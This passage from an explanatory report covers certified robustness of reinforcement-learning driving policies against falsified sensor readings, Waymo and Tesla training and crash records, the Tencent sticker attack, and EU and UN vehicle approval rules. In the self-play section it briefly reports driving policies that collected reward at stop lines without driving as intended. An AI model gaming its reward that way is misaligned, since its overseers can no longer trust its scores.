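An attacker who makes a change of size e at each of 1,000 steps uses e × √1,000 of the total budget ε, so e can be at most ε/31.6.

The lane-keeping car makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. Suppose the policy adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm to the camera's reading, and the attacker's total budget is also 5 cm. The attacker can misreport the position by 5 cm once, or by 1.6 mm at every decision. A badly mounted camera that is always wrong by 5 cm would use a budget of 158 cm. To keep the 74% guarantee, the policy would need noise with a standard deviation of 158 cm, but the car has only 85 cm to spare on each side of its lane. The guarantee is therefore much better suited to brief attacks than to lasting sensor faults.

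Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, 250 steps of Freeway, and a single point of Pong. In Pong and CartPole, the method guaranteed a higher average score against every possible attack within the budget than an ordinary policy achieved under one practical attack. This is a strong result because the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula allows for an environment in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, while in Pong each point starts almost afresh. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the formula cannot be improved without assumptions about the environment, because for every p there is some environment and policy where an attacker can do as much damage as the formula allows. More computing will therefore not make the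 certificate useful for a full game, but using knowledge of how Pong works might.

### Other budgets, and rare bad outcomes

A Euclidean budget poorly describes an attacker who can change a few inputs by any amount. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extends certificates for the average total reward to other budgets, including a limit on how many inputs change.

An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. ReCePS calculates how far an attack with a given budget can shift these probabilities, then finds the least favourable probabilities within that distance. Searching every possible set of probabilities directly would be impractical, so ReCePS uses a standard mathematical conversion to produce a much smaller problem that ordinary software can solve. Mu and colleagues report that it guarantees higher rewards than earlier methods and needs less computation.

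An average can hide a rare disaster. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the ReCePS method to a measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight:

value = (1/β) × ln E[exp(β × total reward)]

E means the average over episodes, and β is a negative number that sets how strongly the measure penalises risk. Suppose one policy always scores 8, while another scores 10 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 9. With β = −0.6, the measure is 8 for the steady policy and 3.8 for the risky one.

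Li and colleagues tested three simulated tasks with both Euclidean budgets and budgets on the sum of the absolute changes. For Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the budgets ranged from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.2 for CartPole and 0.5 for the third task, deciding when to repair a machine whose wear runs from 0 to 10. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine is almost completely worn out.

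Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed values than policies trained on the average, even when the certificate was about the average. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then dropped at −0.8 because the policy had become too cautious. In the machine task, a cautious policy repairs the machine at a lower level of wear, so a somewhat inaccurate reading is less likely to make it miss a needed repair, which may explain why moderate caution helps.

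The advantage was clearest for large budgets, where certificates offer little protection. In Lunar Lander, a budget of 0.2 is four times the noise, which lowers a 95% probability to less than 1% under Kumar and colleagues' formula. Most of the tested range lies above 0.2.

Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, and they say ReCePS assumes the same. They argue informally that an early error affects everything after it. Kumar and colleagues' proof supports the assumption much better for normally distributed noise and a Euclidean budget, because it shows that the worst-case attack uses the whole budget at the start. For other kinds of noise, the assumption would need its own proof.

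### Training a policy that is easier to certify

Since a black-box certificate has to allow for the worst possible environment, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, let their program learn how the environment behaves. Their method, CAROL, repeats four steps during training:

1. Run the policy in the simulator and train a second network, the model, to predict the next state from the current state and action.
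2. Starting from one state, carry the range of possible false readings through the policy to get a range of actions.
3. Carry those actions through the model to get a range of next states and rewards, widened to allow for the model's errors, and continue for several time steps.
4. If the guaranteed reward is too far below the ordinary reward, adjust the policy to narrow the gap.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a state that starts at 1. The action equals the reported state, and the next state and the reward both equal the current state plus the action. Without an attack, the total reward over two steps is 2 + 4 = 6. If an attacker can misreport the state by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the next state lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the second action between 1 and 3. The lowest possible rewards are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the total reward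 is guaranteed to be at least 4.

Calculated ranges tend to widen at every step, even when the real system is stable. Suppose the lane-keeping car corrects a fifth of its offset at each decision, so that any uncertainty about its position shrinks to 80% each time. Simple range arithmetic treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it adds their uncertainties and gets 120%. After twenty decisions, the true uncertainty is about 1% of its starting value, while the calculated range is 38 times as wide as it was at the start. Methods that keep formulas, like the straight-line bounds above, reduce this error but do not remove it. Yang and colleagues trained with simple ranges and used a tighter, slower method for the final certificates.

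CAROL was tested on four simulated robots. Training allowed false readings of up to 0.05 or 0.075, but the certificates covered changes of only 1/255, or about 0.004. Even then, CAROL could not give a good guarantee for Ant over 10 steps or for HalfCheetah over 20, while a normal episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. CAROL's guarantees were still better than those for policies trained with the penalty for abrupt changes, which limits the effect of an attack at each step separately.

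The certificate also depends on the learned model. Yang and colleagues' theorem subtracts a constant multiplied by 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, where δ is the chance that a prediction's error exceeds the allowance and T is the number of steps. In the experiments δ was 0.1, so the multiplier reaches 0.65 after ten steps. To compare CAROL fairly with other methods, Yang and colleagues also certified the policies with five separately trained models, and CAROL's guarantees were only slightly lower than with its own models.

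CAROL's policies also did well under real attacks. The table gives average scores, which are measured and not guaranteed, first without an attack and then under an attack of the size used in training.

| Simulated robot | CAROL's base algorithm | Penalty for abrupt changes | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 → 2,874 | 3,424 → 3,214 | 3,290 → 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 → 406 | 5,369 → 5,327 | 5,697 → 5,362 |
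| HalfCheetah | 7,706 → 2,315 | 3,194 → 3,232 | 5,821 → 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 → 3,617 | 4,272 → 4,444 | 3,784 → 3,774 |

Training for a certificate does not have to ruin a policy, although on HalfCheetah it lowered the undisturbed score by about a quarter. Yang and colleagues used only one method of attack here, and the learned attackers described in the previous section might do more damage.

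### What the guarantees leave out

All of these certificates assume that the attacker can falsify the policy's observations of the state but cannot change the state itself, so they do not cover a push or a loss of grip. They also do not cover the blocker that made a simulated runner fall over, because it changed the runner's observations by actually moving, and by far more than a small ε allows.

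Certificates for other kinds of change exist, but the guarantees are weaker. GS and colleagues run each policy 10,000 times in each of several altered environments. They then calculate a lower limit, at a stated confidence, on the average of each measure the user cares about, such as completing the task or keeping safety violations within a budget. They also adjust for the number of environments, because someone who tested twenty at 95% confidence each could otherwise expect about one wrong guarantee. This method can handle any change that a simulator can produce, but its guarantees are statistical and do not cover the worst case.

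The tasks are also small. The closest to driving is Wu and colleagues' highway simulator, where the policy receives 25 numbers describing its own car and a few others, and chooses among five actions such as changing lane or speeding up. A real car's cameras produce millions of numbers. Wu and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few inputs. Smoothing works better with large inputs because it doesn't analyze the network's internals, but the policy has to work well with the added noise. Everett and colleagues expect future bounds that are faster and tighter to work in CARRL. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help with inputs that nobody can bound.

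Most of the certificates concern reward rather than safety, and for a regulator this is the most important gap. A reward function may subtract points for a collision and add points for speed, so a guaranteed total does not rule out a collision. One answer is to verify safety directly. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes research that does this by calculating all the states a policy can reach and checking that each is safe.

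Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing theorem works for any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, so an engineer can replace "the reward reached the threshold" with "the car stayed in its lane". The formula then gives a guaranteed probability of staying in the lane under attack, without using a reward function.

The engineer still has to estimate p by testing. If the car completes 10,000 simulated drives without leaving its lane, then by the rule of three, p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence. For an attacker whose budget equals σ, the formula then guarantees that the car leaves its lane in at most 0.75% of drives, or one in 133. To guarantee at most one failure in a million under the same attack, the failure rate without an attack would have to be below about 4.4 in a billion. Showing that would take nearly 700 million drives without a failure, compared with 3 million to show a failure rate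 of at most one in a million without an attack.

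## Driving policies trained with reinforcement learning

Waymo and Tesla both say they use reinforcement learning in training the software that drives their cars on public roads, but neither has published a full account of the training. Apple researchers have described in much more detail a policy that learned to drive by reinforcement learning alone, but that policy has only driven in simulation.

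### Learning to drive by self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW in which every road user runs a copy of the same policy. Under this method, called *self-play*, the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. Each copy receives the positions of lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not their destinations. It earns reward for reaching its own destination and loses reward for collisions, poor lane position, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs.

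The researchers gave each simulated car different weights for these rewards and penalties. Some cars get only a very small penalty for running a red light, and a few will drive against the traffic. No car can observe another's weights, so the policy has to learn to cope with bad drivers. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, a full run costs less than $8,000.

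The policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On the benchmark built from scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of these collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Many of the others happened in scenes that started with two road users already overlapping.

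In a longer test, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak because the researchers had reduced the noise in the simulated physics, and all the other cars were controlled by copies of the same policy, also set to put safety first. The policy also received other cars' positions directly instead of having to detect them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues accept that they cannot yet make claims about real roads.

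One project aims to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that the project's policies scored below GIGAFLOW's, disregarded stop signs, relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, and found ways to collect reward at traffic-light stop lines without driving as intended. Self-play can easily teach a policy to expect cooperation, since all the other drivers learned the same habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that self-play can produce driving conventions that work well in the simulator but are incompatible with people. A robustness certificate for sensor errors does not address this problem, because the policy can read every position correctly and still misjudge what a human driver will do.

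Self-play is much slower with camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a faster method in which one network learns by self-play from exact positions and a second learns to copy the first network's actions from images. The second network passed a set score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than a network that learned directly from images by reinforcement learning. The network that would go into a car has therefore learned by imitating one that learned by trial and error.

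### Reinforcement learning in cars on the road

Yang, Jia and colleagues report in *Raw2Drive* that most companies still train driving networks mainly by imitation. These networks learn from situations that human drivers got into, so they have few examples of how to recover from situations a good driver would never get into. Reinforcement learning in a simulator lets a network practice recovering from its own mistakes.

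Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving model acts in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties, with help from a second model, the Critic, that evaluates its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving by real cars, and Waymo generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. The company tests the new version in simulation before deciding whether to release it. The largest models are too slow to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

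Waymo's simulator is partly a learned model too. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar images (lidar measures distances with laser pulses). *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driver-assistance company comma.ai also trains a policy inside a learned simulator, but presents this as learning from human driving data. A learned simulator can generate rare events easily, but a policy trained in it also learns from the simulator's errors. If the simulated wet road has too much grip, for example, the policy will learn to brake too late.

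A separate layer of software in Waymo's cars checks each path that the driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it a "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, so proving that it always works would mean verifying another learned system.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), requires a human to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, which Electrek reproduced, also list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. A longer copy of those notes, in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, mentions training on difficult traffic lights recorded by customers'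 cars and extra rewards for "proactive safety" around small animals.

PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, uses self-play to create difficult traffic, for instance by ordering 60% of the simulated vehicles to change lanes at once. Its *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own". The company's software checks the learned planner's proposals for collisions.

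None of these company accounts gives the full reward function, the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, or the results of attacks on the finished policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of a car's good or bad behaviors came from reinforcement learning.

### Stickers that sent a Tesla into the wrong lane

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019) describes the best-known attack on a production car's steering, though the attack did not target a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, placed stickers on a road. Tesla's Autopilot treated them as lane markings and steered the car into the lane for oncoming traffic. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reports that three stickers were enough to fool the car, a Model S 75.

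The stickers fooled the car's lane-recognition software. Papers on certified policies cite the attack as motivation, and it shows that someone can mislead a real car without access to its computer. But it provides no evidence about how a policy trained by reinforcement learning responds to false readings. Most of the certificates described earlier would not have covered the attack either, because they cover errors of centimetres, and a car that follows a false line into the next lane is off by metres.

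Tesla replied that the attack was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes. That defence is reasonable when an attentive driver is supervising the system, but a robotaxi has no driver.

### Verified and adversarially trained policies

Researchers have tested driving policies against false readings, mostly in simulators. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues studied a policy that parks a simulated Audi. The policy receives 61 lidar distances and some signals from the car, makes five decisions a second, and parks successfully in 96% of attempts.

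The team, which included engineers from Audi, picked three moments when the car was close to other vehicles and defined two dangerous commands for each. Between two parked cars, for example, one dangerous command was nearly full throttle with the wheels turned hard left. They used Marabou, a program that formally verifies neural networks, to check whether the policy would give these commands. With clean readings, the policy gave none of them.

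Next, the researchers added random noise to the lidar readings, which the software scales to between −1 and 1, and ran 1,000 checks for each noise setting. The policy gave the hard-left command in up to 11% of checks. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.6, or 30% of the full range, the command became less common because the car more often stayed still. Staying still is usually safe in a car park but would be dangerous on a motorway.

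Marabou can prove a property for every input in a range, but each of these checks covered only a single set of readings, which gives the same answer as running the network once on it. The study is therefore a random test that uses a verification tool. Bellotti and colleagues leave proofs over ranges of inputs to future work.

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a motorway policy against an attacker that altered both the policy's readings and how traffic responded. The policy received 15 numbers about its own car and its neighbours, and chose among changing lanes, speeding up, slowing down and carrying on. They also added a *safety mask*, a fixed rule that blocks dangerous actions. The mask calculates how much space a following car needs to stop if the car in front brakes hard. If the gap ahead of the policy's car is shorter than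 that, the mask sets the probability of speeding up to zero.

In normal traffic, an attack on the readings increased collisions by 359%, 583% and 1,379% for three standard algorithms. Collisions rose by only 6% for a competing method trained against false readings, and the new policy had no collisions with or without the attack. The competing method's result suggests that adversarial training provides much of the resistance to attacks. The mask probably prevents many of the remaining collisions, but only if it has correct distances.

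In a second test of 100 episodes, the policy joined a busy motorway from a slip road, again without a collision, though by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The researchers also ran the policies on a small wheeled robot in an empty space 8 m square, where the only task was to drive straight. When they added false data to the robot's readings, every policy from two of the standard algorithms turned off course, as did four of the five from the third. All five new policies kept going straight. He and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical guarantees of robustness and safety remain a subject for future research, although the paper's subtitle refers to "safety guarantees".

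### Where 275 million miles comes from

Without a proof, a developer has to rely on the driving record. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same equation as the rule of three. Each mile counts as one trial, and the failure probability is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

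The required test distance depends on the confidence level. At 95% confidence, it is 275 million miles if there are no deaths during the test, and about 435 million if there is one. With no deaths, 99% confidence would require 422 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles.

This test is hard to pass even for a safe fleet. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would still have about a 26% chance of failing. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human rate, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles.

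### The record of driverless cars

The largest published record is Waymo's, which covers the 271.3 million driverless miles mentioned earlier. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

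Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that driverless car companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%, which is still large. The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169.

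An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, keeping only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes at 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes at 81% below. For all included crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

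Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Other companies report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with its supervised system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Those figures measure the software and a human driver together. Tesla says it cannot adjust them for weather, traffic density or time of day, which may affect when people switch the system on.

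Waymo's record is the best evidence that a company can deploy a partly learned driver safely without publishing a robustness certificate for it. The record does not show how much of that safety comes from the learned policy, because the cars also rely on several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, the validation layer and remote staff.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the school district in Austin had documented 19 more cases.

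Waymo finished updating the software on November 17 and filed a formal recall in December. The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. The company's chief safety officer said none of the incidents involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). At least one case also involved human error, a remote assistant's mistake that allowed the car to pass the bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

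In November 2026, NHTSA began a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, from the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Judging whether it did would require the total number of incidents, which is withheld from the public filing, and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus before and after the update.

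Nobody was hit, so the violations do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. A fleet can have an excellent crash record while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects children in a rare situation. The validation layer, which is supposed to enforce traffic laws, did not prevent the violations.

A robustness certificate would probably not have prevented cars from passing school buses with their stop arms out, because a car can make the same wrong decision consistently. It would be more useful to prove that the car never passes such a bus. That proof would also depend on software reliably recognising the stop arm in camera images, which is much harder to guarantee.

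Software updates create another difficulty. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company regularly retrains their software. Suppose the fleet covers 4 million miles a week and each version stays in use for six weeks. By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show with 95% confidence that a version is safer than human drivers on that measure. The fleet would cover that distance in less than four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take 275 million miles without one, or well over a year of driving, and Waymo would have replaced its software many times by then. A developer can use the record of older versions only by arguing that the new version is at least as safe as they were.

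Ordinary driving also gives little evidence about deliberate attacks. Tesla told Tencent's researchers that it had never seen a customer affected by any of their findings, which suggests that such attacks were rare but not that the cars could resist them. Practising on a robotaxi would be harder than practising on a downloadable Go program like KataGo, because Waymo does not publish its driving model. But an attacker can also experiment with a real car and objects on the road, as Tencent's researchers did with a Tesla and stickers.

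## What road vehicle approval asks for

Waymo did not need federal approval of its driving software before carrying passengers in the United States. In the European Union, a manufacturer first needs *type approval*, in which a national authority examines the design and sample vehicles, then lets the manufacturer put more vehicles of the same type on the market. Much of the assessment method comes from engineering standards, most of which are voluntary, but authorities expect manufacturers and assessors to know them.

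None of the laws and standards below requires a robustness certificate. They rely on tests, audits and written arguments, and most cover only some of the reasons a learned controller might fail.

### One wrong reading, several standards

In the lane-keeping example, a 5 cm error in the camera's reading made the car go straight instead of steering left. The standard that applies depends on why the reading was wrong.

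If the camera was faulty, the error falls under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could regain control. Steering out of a lane at motorway speed with nobody at the wheel would probably get the highest rating, ASIL D. For that rating, the standard suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. For software, it lists methods of design, review and testing instead of setting a target failure rate. Formal verification is recommended but not mandatory at the two highest ratings.

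If worn paint misleads a working camera, nothing is broken, so ISO 26262 is of little help. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger it, improve the design or restrict its use, and then test for situations they had not thought of. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks.

The network may also have misjudged worn paint because its training data contained too little of it. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to AI components. It gives guidance on setting safety requirements for a learned component, choosing its data, and monitoring it in use. It also covers robustness, but developers choose the perturbation set and the evidence themselves.

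ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, covers attacks that falsify the camera's data. Engineers trace how someone could reach each part of the vehicle, rate how feasible and harmful each attack could be, and decide how to reduce the risk. UN Regulation 155 makes similar work a legal condition of approval in the EU and many other countries. An authority audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management and then checks the vehicle type. The regulation lists false satellite-navigation messages as a threat, but it sets no limit on how much a false reading may change the car's steering.

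Tencent's sticker attack, which sent a Tesla towards oncoming traffic, could fall outside all of these. The camera worked, so there was no fault under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 does not cover the attack because it was deliberate. A cybersecurity team might also miss it, because the attacker changed the road without altering the car's software or messages.

UL 4600, an American standard, deals with such gaps by requiring a safety case for the whole product. It gives developers long lists of topics to address, including machine learning and security, but sets no minimum level of driving performance. A developer who claims that false lane markings are an acceptable risk has to support the claim, and an assessor can challenge it. The evidence still has to come from fault analysis, tests and security work, so UL 4600 cannot replace the other standards.

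### A driverless taxi seeks approval in the EU

For a driverless taxi that uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the main EU approval rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. They cover vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route between two points, or in a car park.

The manufacturer first declares the operational design domain. The taxi must recognise the limits of this domain, including rain, snow, fog, time of day and road type. If it reaches a limit, it must warn any operator and stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A manufacturer can therefore exclude snow instead of proving that the policy can handle it, provided the taxi can detect snow.

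The manufacturer must also list every input, give its working range, and describe how it affects the taxi's behaviour. This is manageable for a speed sensor but hard for a network that receives millions of pixel values. The only explicit provision on learning requires the manufacturer to document the data processing for systems with "continuous learning algorithms". It would not normally cover a policy that finished its training before approval.

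Next, the authority audits the company's safety management, meaning its procedures for design, testing, suppliers, updates and incidents. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to link their work to the two cybersecurity documents, but need not show any competence in machine learning. An amendment of March 2026 left these competence requirements unchanged, although ISO/PAS 8800 had been available for more than a year.

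The manufacturer sets its own overall safety target, and the authority examines the reasoning behind it. A footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A fleet of 1,500 taxis driving day and night would need about 2.3 years. Manufacturers can't realistically do this before approval, so they have to support the target with simulations, other tests and argument.

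### Exact limits and a few physical tests

For particular traffic situations, the regulation sets numerical limits on what the car does. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the taxi must avoid a collision if the time to impact is longer than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the taxi is closing on the other vehicle. The first term allows for braking at β = 6 m/s², the second for a delay of ρ = 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and the third for the τ = 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the result is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, a gap of about 27 m. The rule applies in all weather if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

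This mathematical limit applies to the whole car's behaviour, not to how the policy responds to false readings. The pass criteria are also meant to cover every safety-relevant combination of speed, curvature, brightness and other conditions in the declared domain, but the authority can test only some of these combinations. For the rest, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the taxi stays under control. Formal verification over a range of speeds and distances would be useful evidence, though the regulation does not require it.

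At least some tests must use a real vehicle, on a track and on public roads. The lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes and includes a vehicle swerving ahead and another driving close alongside. Five minutes at 90 km/h covers 7.5 km, so a policy that left its lane once every 1,000 km on average would pass more than 99% of such tests. The authority can ask for more scenarios, and it simulates internal faults to check that the taxi responds safely.

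The regulation comes closest to this report's subject where it requires a demonstration that the perception systems have "adequate robustness" against sensor malfunction and bad weather. It does not define "adequate" or specify the set of perturbations the systems must withstand. Malfunctions are also a poor substitute for attacks, as the experiments with the simulated robot Ant showed.

The approval rules address attacks through documentation. The manufacturer's hazard analysis must cover intentional tampering with the driving system and cybersecurity threats to its safety, and the authority spot-checks the reasoning. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers deliberately altered inputs more explicitly, but it does not apply directly to vehicles approved under these rules.

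### Watching the taxi after approval

Once the taxi is in service, the manufacturer must immediately notify the authorities of any collision that causes an injury needing medical help, sets off an airbag, or does more than a certain amount of damage. It has a month to report that the taxi drove outside its declared domain or failed to reach a safe stop. It can leave cybersecurity incidents and tampering that cause no such events until the annual report, which is slow if an attacker has found an attack that works on every car of the type.

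The rules cover dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. A manufacturer that modifies its software to remove a newly found, unreasonable risk has to report it within a month. In the EU, Waymo would probably have had to report its software fix for stopped school buses.

For now, a manufacturer can register only 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to lift this limit for automated parking, where the car drives at no more than 30 km/h, and adds specific tests for it. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

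### Deciding whether to trust the simulator

Simulation can supply much of the evidence, but the European Commission does not allow approval on simulation alone. The manufacturer must compare the simulator with physical measurements, estimate its errors and add safety margins where the results are uncertain. It must also vary the simulator's settings to find which affect the results most. This tests the robustness of the simulator, but not whether the policy can cope with false readings.

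The standard ISO/PAS 34506, published in November 2026, sets out how to qualify a *virtual test environment*. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes the standard's three levels, which cover how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. A manufacturer can submit the results as supporting evidence under the new UN rules, but still has to meet those rules.

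The standard is especially relevant to reinforcement learning because a developer may train and test a policy in the same simulator. If the simulator's wet roads have too much grip, a policy that brakes too late for real wet roads will still stop the simulated car in time. Comparing simulated braking distances with those of a real car on a wet track would expose the error.

However, matching a set of reference measurements may not be enough. A policy in training tries millions of unusual manoeuvres, and it may find one that works only because of an error in the simulator. Testers therefore need to check the simulator in the situations the policy exploits. This is harder when the simulator is a neural network, such as Waymo's World Model. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a British company developing self-driving software, welcomed the standard but said he looked forward to it covering the latest simulation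 methods.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's decisions. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country has to write it into national law before it becomes binding there.

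Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United Nations (2026) formally notified them of the regulation on 30 July, six months before that date.

Both texts cover cars that let the driver stop watching the road in some conditions and cars that need no driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but do not have to follow fixed test procedures. The main evidence is a safety case. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which analyses the draft global regulation, authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests if they doubt the safety case.

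This approach is looser than the EU's long list of scenarios. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the session report on its page *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The looser approach gives manufacturers of learned systems more room to choose suitable evidence, including robustness certificates, but makes the outcome depend more on the assessors' skill.

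The human benchmark is similarly flexible. A proposed change to the UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark, without presuming that any one method is better. The benchmark is fairly clear for some attacks. For example, a careful driver would not follow three stickers into oncoming traffic, so a car that does so falls short. The benchmark gives much less guidance about falsified camera data, because nobody can edit what a human driver sees.

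### Self-certification in the United States, a mandatory standard in China

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can test vehicles, investigate defects and require recalls, but it does not approve a vehicle model before sale. The federal standards cover areas such as brakes and crash protection, and none yet includes a test of how well an automated system drives. Some states, including California, require a permit for driverless operation.

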